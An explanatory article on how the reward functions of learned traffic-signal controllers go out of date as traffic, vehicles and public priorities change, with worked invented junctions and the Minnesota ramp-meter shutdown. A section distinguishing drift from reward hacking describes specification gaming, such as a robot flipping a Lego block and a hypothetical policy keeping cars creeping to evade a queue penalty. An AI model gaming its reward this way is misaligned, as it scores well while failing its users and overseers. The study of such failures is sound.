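# Specification drift in long-running learned controllers

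## What a learned controller optimises, and what it means for its objective to drift

A learned controller is a program that operates equipment, such as the traffic lights at a junction, using a rule it learned through trial and error. Engineers write a formula that scores the results, called the reward function, and a training procedure searches for a rule, called the policy, that scores well on it. Most research on learned traffic controllers is done in simulation, but a few controllers have run on real roads, including one that set speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

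A controller like this may run for years. Over that time, traffic grows, vehicles change and the responsible agencies revise their aims, but the formula stays the same. Specification drift has occurred when a formula that once served the agencies' aims acceptably no longer does.

### How a signal controller learns

The method behind these controllers is reinforcement learning, a loop of observation, action and reward. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, gives a complete worked case, a simulation of a real four-way junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road that uses vehicle counts from sensors under the road. At the start of each green phase the controller receives its observations: how many vehicles stand still in each lane, how long they have waited, which phase is green and for how long. Its action is one number, the length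 of the green, anywhere from 15 to 60 seconds. It cannot touch the order of the phases or the three-second yellow. The simulator then runs the green and returns a reward:

$$r_t = 0.3\,N_t - 0.3\,Q_t - 0.3\,\frac{W_t}{10}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of vehicles that got through, $Q_t$ the number in the queue and $W_t$ their accumulated waiting time. (Alsaqabi also scales the two penalties by the number of lanes and caps the total.)

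Training repeats this loop for 500,000 steps over simulated 24-hour days. The policy is a small neural network, and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts it so that green times with better-than-expected results become more likely. These results include later rewards as well as the next one, and a discount factor sets how much the later ones count. Alsaqabi's value of 0.995 gives a planning horizon of very roughly 200 decisions. The horizon, observations, permitted actions and hard limits all shape what the controller does, so the word specification covers them as well as the reward function.

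The trained policy cut average delay to 27 seconds per vehicle, compared with 42 seconds for a conventional controller that responds to queues and 51 seconds for fixed timings. Alsaqabi then froze the policy, so it still reacts to traffic but no longer learns.

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this pattern "train-then-fix" and argue against it wherever a reward signal remains available after launch. Two of their cases are real learned systems, though neither controls traffic signals. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, collects fresh data and updates its policy every one and a half to two hours. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders has learned from live results since 2021 and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. An agency could also take a middle course by retraining its signal controller on a schedule, such as every spring.

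Neither continual learning nor scheduled retraining changes the reward function by itself. Both refit the policy to the reward function under current traffic, so if the reward function has gone wrong, they fit the policy more closely to the wrong target. Behdin and colleagues list "evolving goals" as a separate source of change, which designers or stakeholders usually impose from outside. But they do not rate it the main driver in any of their cases, and their accounts of Cursor and Lyft describe no revision of the reward.

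### Why the reward is a stand-in

Researchers usually don't reward a traffic signal controller directly for shortening journeys, even though that is what most drivers want from it. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. Travel time depends partly on things the signal does not control, such as how fast a vehicle travels on an open road. It is also known only when the trip ends, after many signals have affected it, so it carries little information about any one decision.

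Researchers therefore score quantities they can measure right after an action, usually several at once, each with a weight. The survey lists nine, including queue length, waiting time, speed, stops and throughput (the number of vehicles served), but not pedestrian waiting time. The specification covers pedestrians separately, through a minimum green time that lets them finish crossing. This is a hard limit, and the controller gets no reward for meeting it.

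Wei and colleagues worry that the policy that scores highest on such a formula is not guaranteed to minimise travel time, and that small differences in the weights can change the results dramatically, with no principled way to choose those weights. Alsaqabi's simulation offers coarse evidence on the second worry, because it removes whole terms instead of adjusting their weights. Removing the waiting-time term raised average delay by 10%, removing the queue term raised it by 17.5%, and removing both raised it by 175%, which made the learned controller much worse than fixed timings. Queues and waiting times overlap, so either term can probably compensate for much of the other's absence, and how much a weight matters depends on what else is in the formula.

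Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared rewards directly. They simulated a junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated the model with three and a half months of sensor data, and trained the same kind of controller on a range of reward functions, ten times each. They kept the best of the ten and judged it by one yardstick, the average time a vehicle spent stopped. Some of their results, in seconds per vehicle:

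| What the reward counts | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay (time lost against the maximum speed) | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| No learning: conventional vehicle-actuated control | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

The stopped-time row is surprising because that reward is the same measure used to evaluate the controllers, yet under heavy traffic it produced almost twice as much stopping as a reward for speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speeds and queues describe a single moment, which suits the learning method, whereas stopped time carries information about earlier moments. A reward that looks less like the aim can therefore serve it better, so nobody can judge a reward function just by reading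 it. The ranking also changes with traffic. The delay reward came third under high demand and tenth under low demand, counting the two conventional controllers in the comparison.

These results cover one junction and one learning algorithm, with a planning horizon of only about five decisions. They also leave out pedestrians, because the simulation never ran the junction's pedestrian-only stage. The work was later used to manage real traffic, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues note that the automatic calibration can be repeated regularly to keep a site performing well, which means retraining on an unchanged reward.

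### An invented junction

The following example is invented, and it has only two signal plans so that the arithmetic stays visible. Per hour, the plans give these results:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay (vehicle-hours) | 100 | 110 |
| Stops (thousands) | 4 | 5 |
| Pedestrian waiting (pedestrian-hours) | 20 | 11 |
| Reward: −(delay + 10 × thousands of stops) | −140 | −160 |
| Full cost to the city | 150 | 165.5 |

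A controller that maximises this reward learns to run plan A. The city also counts pedestrian waiting, which the reward omits, at 0.5 per pedestrian-hour. This adds a penalty of 10 to plan A and 5.5 to plan B. Plan A is still better for the city, because plan B would save nine pedestrian-hours, worth 4.5, but increase the penalty for delay and stops by 20.

The formula omits pedestrians but still ranks the right plan first. Practically every reward function is incomplete, and an incomplete one can still be good enough. This one relies on the unwritten assumption that pedestrian waiting is too small, or matters too little, to change the ranking. It also relies on there being few plans to compare. A real controller ranks a great many possible timings, and an omission that doesn't affect the choice between A and B might affect the choice between two others.

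Delay and stops are performance metrics here, meaning they are measured and included in the reward function. Pedestrian waiting is an oversight metric if the city measures and watches it. If the city does not, the controller's score will not show when pedestrian waiting changes.

### Assumptions, specification and requirements

Requirements engineering, the part of software work that establishes what a system has to achieve, has a standard way of expressing the idea that a design is right only relative to assumptions about the world. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave describes the paper as establishing precisely what requirements, specifications and domain knowledge are and how they relate. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary that draws on the paper, gives the following definitions. A requirement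 expresses what the customer wants. A domain assumption describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is a statement that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as $E, S \vdash R$, meaning that one must be able to deduce the requirement ($R$) from the specification ($S$) and the assertions about the environment ($E$). His running example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with their floor, but the program can only read sensors and switch a motor. The deduction therefore also needs facts about the shaft, such as that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. If a different motor lets the car travel 12 inches, it overshoots the floor even though the program still meets its specification.

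*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) treats requirements work under this scheme as complete once somebody has found suitable assumptions and a specification to go with them, and the rest as largely implementation. For a controller that runs for a decade, the work stays complete only while those assumptions hold. The controller's design assumptions are statements about traffic, vehicles, sensors or priorities that must be true for the reward function to be right.

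The lift's program follows from its specification, whereas a learned controller's policy comes from training on a specification and may fit it well or badly. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to machine learning, using a simulated automatic braking system as a demonstration, and identify assumptions that change over time as one cause of failure. They distinguish three repairs: adapt the system and keep the requirements, refine the requirements, or spell out the assumptions and so limit where the system may operate. The first repair includes both retraining on new data and changing the control logic. That class is too broad for someone who maintains a reward function, because it groups retraining, which leaves the reward formula unchanged, with revising the formula itself.

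### Drift, original misspecification and stale policies

Three things are enough to separate the cases: the reward function $r$, which stays fixed; the conditions $C_t$ at time $t$, such as traffic volumes, vehicle types and what the detectors register; and the stakeholder priorities $P_t$, meaning how the agencies and the people affected rank the possible outcomes. Launch is $t = 0$. The reward function is adequate at time $t$ if, under conditions $C_t$, a policy trained well on $r$ gives results that are acceptable under $P_t$.

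- Original misspecification: $r$ was already inadequate at launch, whether or not anyone noticed.
- Specification drift: $r$ was adequate at launch and is inadequate at some later $t$, because $C_t$ or $P_t$ has changed.
- Stale policy: $r$ is still adequate at $t$, but the installed policy, a product of older conditions, scores well below what a newly trained one would score on the same $r$.

Retraining alone is the right fix only when the policy is stale. Suppose a new housing estate sends more cars down the side street at the invented junction, and the installed policy still gives that street its old short green. If the timings that now score best on the formula would also suit the city, the policy is stale and the formula does not need to change.

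The same definitions apply to the rest of the specification, so a detector layout or a minimum green time can drift too. The cases can also occur together, as when a policy goes stale while its reward function drifts. Telling them apart requires comparing launch and current conditions under both launch and current priorities, and even a careful study may not include everything this requires. Alsaqabi tested a weekday-trained policy on weekend traffic, where it cut delay by more than 40% compared with fixed timings. This result is encouraging, but the study did not compare the policy with a weekend-trained one, so we do not know how much performance it lost by being out of date.

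No formula defines "acceptable", so someone has to say what was good enough at launch. A real city may not have recorded a figure like the invented 0.5.

Drift can be hard to distinguish from a design mistake when a better signal attracts drivers from other roads and the new traffic undermines the formula. Jackson requires the assertions to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and he notes that traffic patterns are notoriously hard to predict in this respect. By his standard, the designers made a mistaken prediction at launch. The definitions above class the case as drift if the formula worked acceptably until the new drivers came, though the label matters less than having a record of what the designers assumed.

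### Other uses of the term

"Specification drift" has no settled definition, and most of the uses a search finds concern software. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for a case in which, after a move to new development tools, three of the six AI personas in a written description had been replaced by three that nobody had specified. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) uses "silent drift" for program code that changes while its written specification does not. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports both that coding agents depart from the specification and that specifications go out of date as the code changes. All three describe a mismatch between a document and a product. A traffic controller, however, can match its document exactly and still have drifted, because the mismatch is with the outside world.

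Work on reinforcement learning comes closer to the idea of a drifting objective but uses other terms. *BECON* (2026) separates "task drift", a change in what is desirable or feasible, from "environment drift", a change in how the world responds to actions or in the reward and cost functions. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns ten points for touching an object and is later punished for touching it, and classes this change as "real" drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats a person's reward function as changing with their state of mind.

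The robot, though, receives the new reward, and the agent in *BECON* gets at least partial information about the new task. A signal controller with a fixed reward formula gets neither. When the city's priorities change, the controller's reward is still calculated the same way, so learning from that reward cannot correct the problem. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this outcome without naming it, noting that as preferences evolve, a system that was effective may become less so, or even counterproductive.

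### Drift is not reward hacking

Reward hacking can look like objective drift from outside, since both can produce a high score and poor results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. DeepMind (2020), which calls the behaviour specification gaming, gives the example of a robot that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it as its designers wanted.

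Traffic rewards have gaps of this kind. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues point out that a queue-length reward does not penalise vehicles that creep forward in congestion, because moving vehicles do not count as queued. They do not report a policy that learned to keep cars creeping, but one that did would score well without helping anyone. This could happen on the first day, with traffic and priorities exactly as the designers expected.

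Drift requires a change in the world but no new behaviour from the controller. At the invented junction, the controller runs plan A, as everyone intended. If the city later comes to prefer plan B, the objective has drifted even though the controller has not exploited any gap in it. The two faults can still occur together, because a gap that was harmless under the old priorities may do considerable harm under the new ones, and further training will lead the policy to exploit it.

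*Controllable AI* (2026), which covers generative models such as chatbots, makes the same distinction between a learned reward going stale and being exploited. A common safeguard for these models is a penalty that keeps the policy close to a trusted earlier version. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuing the reward, but it fixes neither problem. A frozen traffic policy is the extreme case of this safeguard. It learns no new exploits after launch, but its specification can still drift.

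## How changes in traffic and vehicles make a reward function wrong

A reward function can go out of date even when the agencies want the same things they wanted at launch, because engineers wrote it for a particular mix of traffic and vehicles. This can happen in at least four ways: a weight may stand for a physical fact that changes, a measurement may stop tracking what it was chosen to represent, the effect of a small omission may grow, or the controller may alter the traffic around it. The evidence comes from conventional signal-timing software, simulations and arithmetic. None of the studies below followed a learned controller on a real road until its reward function failed.

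### A weight that stands for a physical fact

Signal engineers were trading delay against stops long before anyone trained a controller to do it. TRANSYT, a signal-timing program that Britain's Road Research Laboratory described in 1969, scores a timing plan with a performance index:

$$PI = D + K \times S$$

Here $D$ is delay in seconds, $S$ is the number of stops, and $K$, the stop penalty, is the number of seconds of delay that one stop counts for. Alshayeb, Stevanovic and Park (2021), in *Field-Based Prediction Models for Stop Penalty in Traffic Signal Timing Optimization*, tie $K$ to fuel. In their definition it is the time a vehicle would have to stand idling to burn as much fuel as one stop costs:

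$$K = \frac{\text{fuel to slow down and speed up again}}{\text{fuel per second of idling}}$$

With this $K$, the plan with the lowest index also wastes the least fuel at the signals. The invented junction's reward has the same kind of weight, a penalty of 10 vehicle-hours per thousand stops, or 36 seconds per stop.

Published values of $K$ vary widely. Synchro, a widely used timing program, uses 10 seconds, mostly to balance delay against stops. Alshayeb and colleagues collect older estimates, including 20 seconds from Robertson and colleagues and 60 from Courage and Parapar. Akcelik calculated 54 seconds for light vehicles, 104 for heavy vehicles and 60 for a fleet with 10% heavy vehicles. Some of the variation comes from method, since Courage and Parapar counted the fuel burnt while standing as part of the stop.

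More recently, Stevanovic and colleagues separated the two, but with only one vehicle and one driver. Alshayeb and colleagues applied the same method to field data from 177 vehicle models over 41,385 miles in Michigan. Light trucks had stop penalties roughly 1.2 to 3 times those of cars. The penalty also ranged from 15 to 350 seconds depending on the speed a vehicle reached after the stop, so a single constant was a rough fit from the start.

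A simple average of Akcelik's figures of 54 and 104 seconds, weighted by the share of heavy vehicles, gives 59 seconds when that share is 10%, close to his 60, and 69 seconds when it is 30%. If a new freight depot beside the road caused that increase, the right penalty would rise by about ten seconds although nobody's priorities had changed. *Analyzing and Optimizing the Emission Impact of Intersection Signal Control* reports simulations in which heavy vehicles caused most of the emissions despite their small share of traffic, and the best signal timing depended on that share. The right $K$ also depends on the aim. Alshayeb (2022) found in *Environmental Performance Measures in Optimizing Traffic Signals for Fuel and Emissions Efficiency* that the timing that burns the least fuel does not necessarily minimise every emission.

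Electric cars are a harder case. All 177 models in the field data had combustion engines, so the data contain no value for electric cars, and even the direction of the change is not obvious. An electric car recovers part of its energy when it brakes, so a stop uses less energy, which lowers the fraction. But it also uses very little energy standing still, which raises the fraction because that energy is the denominator.

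Suppose a combustion car uses 60 units of energy per stop and 1 unit per second of standing, while an electric car uses 15 and 0.1 (these numbers are invented). Their stop penalties are then 60 and 150 seconds. If a fleet changes from all combustion cars to an even mix of the two, the average stop uses 37.5 units and the average second of standing uses 0.55, so $K$ rises from 60 to about 68 seconds even though the average stop uses over a third less energy.

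Whether the weight should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. An agency that wanted to minimise energy should raise it slightly. An agency that treated delay as people's time and added a charge for the fuel burnt in each stop should lower the charge.

This example uses the second reading at the invented junction and assumes that 24 of the 36 seconds stood for fuel and the other 12 for discomfort and crash risk. A new plan C has less delay than plan A (90 vehicle-hours) but more stops (5,500), and the same pedestrian waiting. Under the written reward, plan A scores −140 and plan C −145. If each electric car cuts the fuel part of a stop by 75%, as in the numbers above, the correct penalty falls steadily as the fleet changes, reaching 24 seconds when two-thirds of the cars are electric. Beyond that point plan C is better for the city, but the formula still ranks plan A first. The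 weight was slightly wrong from the first electric car onwards, but for years the error did not change which plan ranked first.

The 75% is invented but plausible. In the Korean simulation study *교차로 제어 유형에 따른 전기차 에너지 절감 효과*, electric vehicles used up to 83% less energy than combustion vehicles at junctions, though that figure covers more than the stop itself.

A designer can avoid a fixed stop penalty by putting an energy model inside the reward. *Carbon Dioxide Emission Reduction-Oriented Optimal Control of Traffic Signals in Mixed Traffic* does this for a learned signal controller, whose reward counts carbon dioxide from the fuel that combustion vehicles burn and the energy that electric ones use. Such a reward can follow the fleet mix if the controller's data distinguish the two kinds of vehicle, but it still contains constants that go out of date. One is the carbon dioxide emitted per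 unit of electricity, which changes as power stations change. The vehicle models are also a weakness, since a review by Alshayeb, Stevanovic and colleagues concluded that the fuel and emissions models available for signal timing are relatively old.

### A measurement that stops tracking its target

In the comparison by Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, the best reward used average vehicle speed. Suppose a city adopts such a reward to move people quickly. The reward works as long as vehicles on every approach carry about the same number of people.

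Another invented junction has 900 vehicles an hour on the main road and 300 on the side street. At launch, every vehicle is a car, with an average of 1.5 people in it. Some years later, a third of the cars on the main road are automated and empty, on their way to park or to collect someone. On the side street, 20 of the 300 vehicles are now buses with 40 people each.

| | Green favours main road | Green favours side street |
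|---|---|---|
| Speed on main road (km/h) | 40 | 35 |
| Speed on side street (km/h) | 20 | 30 |
| Average over vehicles, at launch and later | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| Average over people, at launch | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| Average over people, later | 28.5 | 32.1 |

The two averages agree exactly at launch but later rank the plans in opposite orders. The reward does not reflect this difference because the number of vehicles and their speeds have not changed. A road sensor registers an empty car just as it registers a full one, so retraining on fresh data would produce the same policy.

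As people switch from driving to cycling, the controller's score comes to depend partly on how they travel, although the city wanted it to reflect how well the signal serves them. If the detectors miss bicycles, the reward leaves out everyone who switches. If the detectors count them, average speed falls as cycling grows, because bicycles are slower than cars on an open road, and the score gets worse even if no cyclist has to wait.

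### An omission that grows

The reward for the first invented junction could safely omit pedestrian waiting at launch, because plan B saved waiting worth only 4.5 to the city while adding 20 in delay and stops. If a station opens nearby and the number of pedestrians grows fivefold, the saving is worth 22.5. Assuming that the extra pedestrians do not slow the vehicles, plan B is now better for the city, with a total penalty of 187.5 against 190 for plan A. The city still values a pedestrian-hour at 0.5, and the reward still gives plan A −140 and plan B −160, so it favours the wrong plan. The city could have calculated at launch that its ranking of the plans would reverse when pedestrian numbers reached about 4.4 times their initial level.

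Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, provide evidence from simulations that the size of an omission can depend on the vehicle mix. They modelled 18 junctions in Colorado Springs without traffic signals, with automated vehicles making up 40% to 90% of traffic in ten-point steps. Within 30 metres of a junction, each automated vehicle uses a learned policy to decide whether to stop or go, and the human drivers behind it have to do the same.

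Islam and Li measure neglect by maximum starvation, the longest unbroken spell during which the average wait on some approach exceeded 60 seconds. Under an earlier learned method with no fairness term in its reward, maximum starvation ranged from 270 to 437 seconds of a 500-second measurement window, depending on the share of automated vehicles. The harm from leaving out fairness therefore varied by about 60% with the mix of vehicles. When they added a penalty for uneven queues, maximum starvation fell to 139.5 seconds with 90% automated vehicles. They also added a term for collision risk, so the fairness penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Ordinary traffic signals with no automated vehicles left at least one approach starved for the whole 500 seconds.

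Each simulation held the share constant, so the study does not show how a controller performs while the share changes. But it suggests that a fairness term that looks unnecessary with one fleet may matter a good deal with another.

### Traffic that responds to the controller

In the cases so far, the world would have changed whatever the controller did. A controller can also cause the change itself. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of feedback around a learned system:

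- Control feedback runs from observations to actions. A queue builds up and the signal extends the green. The rule stays the same.
- Behaviour feedback runs from results to the policy. Engineers retrain the controller on last year's traffic and the rule changes.
- Exogenous feedback runs from the system into the world around it. Drivers discover that the main road has become quick, and some of them change their route.

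The reward misses exogenous feedback because it only scores what the sensors measure within the planning horizon. Alsaqabi's controller looks ahead roughly 200 decisions of 15 to 60 seconds each, or about one to three and a half hours, but drivers may take weeks to settle into a new route. If that route runs through a residential street with no detectors, the extra traffic there never enters the reward, however long the controller runs.

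In principle, a designer could include such effects in the formula by using more sensors and a longer horizon. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and call exogenous feedback "fundamentally unavoidable". They also associate it with drift, but in a narrower sense than specification drift, covering only changes that the system itself sets off. This sense excludes the arrival of electric cars at the junction, which would have happened without the system.

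In Los Gatos, California, drivers congested suburban roads after routing software predicted a short cut that stopped being quick once many people took it. Evidence for signal controllers is more limited. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, warn that a signal that learns to shorten its own queue may send more vehicles to its neighbours. In their simulation of 16 signals, the other signals' learning seemed to be only a minor obstacle, though they expected the effect to be clearer in more complex networks. Their simulated vehicles also had fixed origins and destinations on a small grid, so the study could not show traffic shifting from one part of a city to another.

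Retraining can make this kind of drift worse. Once the main road has attracted extra drivers, new data will show heavier demand there, and a policy trained on those data may give the road even more green time. That would attract more drivers, and the traffic measured at the detectors would seem to justify each round of training.

Islam and Li include part of this loop in their design. A central program lowers the routing penalty on streets that are short of automated vehicles, and the vehicles may then take a detour of up to 20% to use them. But the base penalty depends only on length, so a quiet residential street is treated the same as a main road of equal length. The design accounts for route choice but not for its effect on residents.

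*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), another paper from the same group, locates the risks of reinforcement learning in the initial specification and recommends careful design before launch. Careful design would probably catch a bad stop penalty. It is less likely to catch exogenous feedback, because the designers would have to predict how thousands of drivers will respond to the controller before it is switched on.

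### When only the policy is out of date

Many changes in traffic leave the reward function perfectly sound. The simulation by Alegre and colleagues is an early and clear example. Each of its 16 signals learned separately, with a simple table of values instead of a neural network, and earned a reward for reducing the time that vehicles had spent waiting:

$$r_t = W_t - W_{t+1}$$

where $W_t$ is the accumulated waiting time at the junction before an action and $W_{t+1}$ the waiting time after it. The traffic alternated between two patterns every 20,000 steps. In the balanced pattern, one vehicle entered every three seconds on each of eight routes. In the unbalanced one, a vehicle entered every two seconds on each west–east route and every six seconds on each north–south route. The total number of vehicles was the same in both.

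Under the balanced pattern, the trained signals cut total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for fixed green times. Alegre and colleagues then switched the pattern and, in one experiment, stopped all learning at the same time. Waiting time rose rapidly and kept oscillating.

In another experiment, the signals kept learning. Those that observed both the queues and the density of traffic on each approach soon returned to their earlier performance, which did not drop when the unbalanced pattern came back. Signals that observed only queues had to relearn the pattern because new experience had overwritten the old values. Coarser queue measurements worsened performance further, with up to three times as much waiting after one of the switches.

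By the definitions given earlier, the frozen signals had a stale policy. Waiting time was an equally good target under both traffic patterns, and further learning restored performance without changing the reward formula. The queue-only signals are a mixed case because their reward was sound, but their observations, which are also part of the specification, did not suit changing traffic. Alegre and colleagues conclude that better sensors may help more than cleverer learning algorithms.

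The study could not have detected a wrong reward function, though, because it measured the signals' performance by total waiting time, the same quantity the reward was based on. Its graphs would have looked the same even if waiting time had stopped reflecting what the city wanted.

Islam and Li also handle different shares of automated vehicles by retraining. They trained a separate policy for each share, which took 30 to 40 hours of computing each, and report a single set of reward weights, with 0.2 for uneven queues and 0.5 for collision risk. This approach is right if those weights suit a fleet with 40% automated vehicles as well as one with 90%, but they did not test that.

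One change in vehicles can require both retraining the controller and revising its reward function. *Analytical Framework for Evaluating Traffic Capacity Impacts of Electric Vehicles' Regenerative Braking* (2025) combines a physical model with test drives and volunteers' driving logs, and finds that stronger energy recovery reduces the number of vehicles a road can carry. Its measurements do not yet include the drivers following an electric car. If the effect holds on real roads, electrification changes how queues discharge at a green light, which retraining can handle, but it also changes how heavily the reward function should penalize a stop, which has to be revised separately. An agency that retrains after the fleet changes may see delay improve and wrongly conclude that it has dealt with electric cars.

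### What an old formula is evidence of

Even after conditions change, a written reward is still a clue to what its designers wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as an observation about the designer's true aim, interpreted only in light of the conditions the designer had in mind. Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in those conditions.

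Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express the true aim, and $\tilde M$ the conditions at the time of design. A controller that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces certain average results $\tilde\phi$, such as so much delay and so much pedestrian waiting. The probability that a designer with aim $w^*$ would write $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

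The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the value of those results by the true weights, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this round, to give the probability of each possible aim once the formula is known:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the prior probability of the aim $w^*$. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over all the formulas the designer could have written, so an aim does not become more probable just because it scores every outcome highly.

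In the invented junction, the written reward gives pedestrian waiting a weight of zero. With the launch traffic and only plans A and B to choose from, every weight from zero up to about 2.2 leads to plan A. A competent designer could therefore have thought any weight in that range was correct and still written the same formula, so we can infer from it only that the true weight was probably below 2.2.

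If pedestrian numbers grow fivefold, weights below about 0.44 still favour plan A, while those above favour plan B. If every weight between zero and 2.2 was equally likely at the start, there is an 80% chance that the designer would want plan B. A different starting assumption could change that percentage a lot, but the old formula would still be good evidence for plan A under the old traffic and poor evidence under the new.

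Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, and does not think of lava, but the test maps contain 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot has no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each square. A robot using the method samples many reward functions that fit the designer's formula and plans for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

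The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrain types. Traffic detection may have the same weakness. A camera system that must label every vehicle as a car, bus or lorry will give one of those labels to a new type of vehicle, so the reward is calculated without any information that the vehicle is new.

This method would be difficult to apply to a real junction, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several of the reasons. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the range of possible aims includes something close to the true one. It has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in a complex environment. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangerous ones such as lava. This caution is awkward for a traffic signal, which has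 to serve whatever arrives and cannot avoid unfamiliar traffic the way a robot can walk round an unfamiliar square.

The model of the designer is also simple, allowing for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption that the designer picks a reward that produces close to the best results in the original environment. An engineer who accepted the software's default stop penalty of 10 seconds did not choose it that way, so the number is weak evidence of what the city wanted, even at launch.

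Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true aim stays fixed while the environment changes. Their method gives a reason to distrust an old reward function at a junction that now has five times as many pedestrians, but it does not account for a city coming to care more about each pedestrian.

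## How changes in public priorities make a reward function wrong

At the first invented junction, plan B became the better choice once five times as many pedestrians used the crossing. It can also become the better choice with no change in traffic, if the city decides that pedestrians' time matters more than it used to think.

The real cases below come from outside machine learning. They are a rule-based controller on Minnesota's freeways and two official measures of road performance, one Californian and one federal.

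### Reweighting, new aims and new authority

An agency reweights when it keeps its list of aims but changes how much each one counts. The invented city valued pedestrian waiting at 0.5 per pedestrian-hour. If a later council values it at 4, the full costs at launch traffic become 220 for plan A and 204 for plan B. Plan B is then better, but the written reward still ranks plan A higher. If the city already counts pedestrians and times their waits, adding a term with the new weight and retraining may be enough to fix the reward.

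Adding a new aim to the reward function takes more work. Suppose the city decides to reduce traffic noise at night. Nobody has measured noise at the junction or knows how it differs between signal plans, and the controller's observations don't include it. Somebody has to install sensors or build a model before anyone can write a noise term.

Authority can also pass to a body with different priorities, as when a regional government takes over a city street and manages it for through traffic. Residents and drivers may want what they wanted before, but what counts as acceptable now depends on the new body's priorities. An election can also change official priorities in a day, and the next election can reverse the change.

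### Minnesota's ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entrance that releases waiting vehicles at a controlled rate, so that they merge more safely and the freeway doesn't clog. The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) first tested ramp meters in 1969 and had installed about 430 around Minneapolis and St Paul by 2000, according to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). These meters followed fixed rules and were not learned controllers.

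Liu, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Employment of the Traffic Management Lab for the Evaluation and Improvement*, describe those rules. The program, called ZONE, divided each freeway into stretches of three to six miles that usually ended at a bottleneck. Every 30 seconds it calculated how many vehicles the metered ramps in a stretch could let in:

$$\text{ramp entries} = X + B + S - A - U$$

Here $X$ is the number of vehicles leaving by the exits, $B$ the capacity of the bottleneck, $S$ the spare room on the freeway, $A$ the traffic already arriving along it and $U$ the traffic from ramps without meters. The aim was to use as much of the freeway's capacity as possible. The formula does not include how long anyone waits on a ramp.

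Ramp waits of 10 to 15 minutes became common at peak times. David Levinson, a researcher who studied the meters, writes in streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* that some waits exceeded 20 minutes by the late 1990s. He reports that the engineers did not see ramp delay as an important metric and were satisfied that total delay had fallen if the freeway carried more vehicles at higher speeds. In 1999 MnDOT's chief ramp-meter engineer told a Minneapolis newspaper that drivers with no faster route should "change jobs or change houses".

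A state senator, Dick Day, campaigned to switch the meters off. MnDOT commissioned three university studies, none of which involved a shutdown, but in 2000 the legislature ordered a real one. The meters went off on 16 October and stayed off until December. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives the main results:

- Freeway travel times rose by 22%.
- Freeway volume fell by 9%.
- Crashes rose by 26%, after an adjustment for the season.

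Cambridge Systematics, the consultants who ran the study, counted 261 peak-period crashes with the ramp meters on and 476 with them off. The seasonal adjustment matters a good deal, because they expected 377 crashes in the second period even with the meters on, due to shorter days and worse weather.

The consultants valued metering at about $40 million a year to travellers. Shorter journeys accounted for only $247,000 of this, because the time drivers saved on the freeway barely exceeded the time they lost on the ramps. More predictable journeys contributed $25.4 million, fewer crashes $18.2 million, and lower emissions $4.1 million, while extra fuel use cost $8 million.

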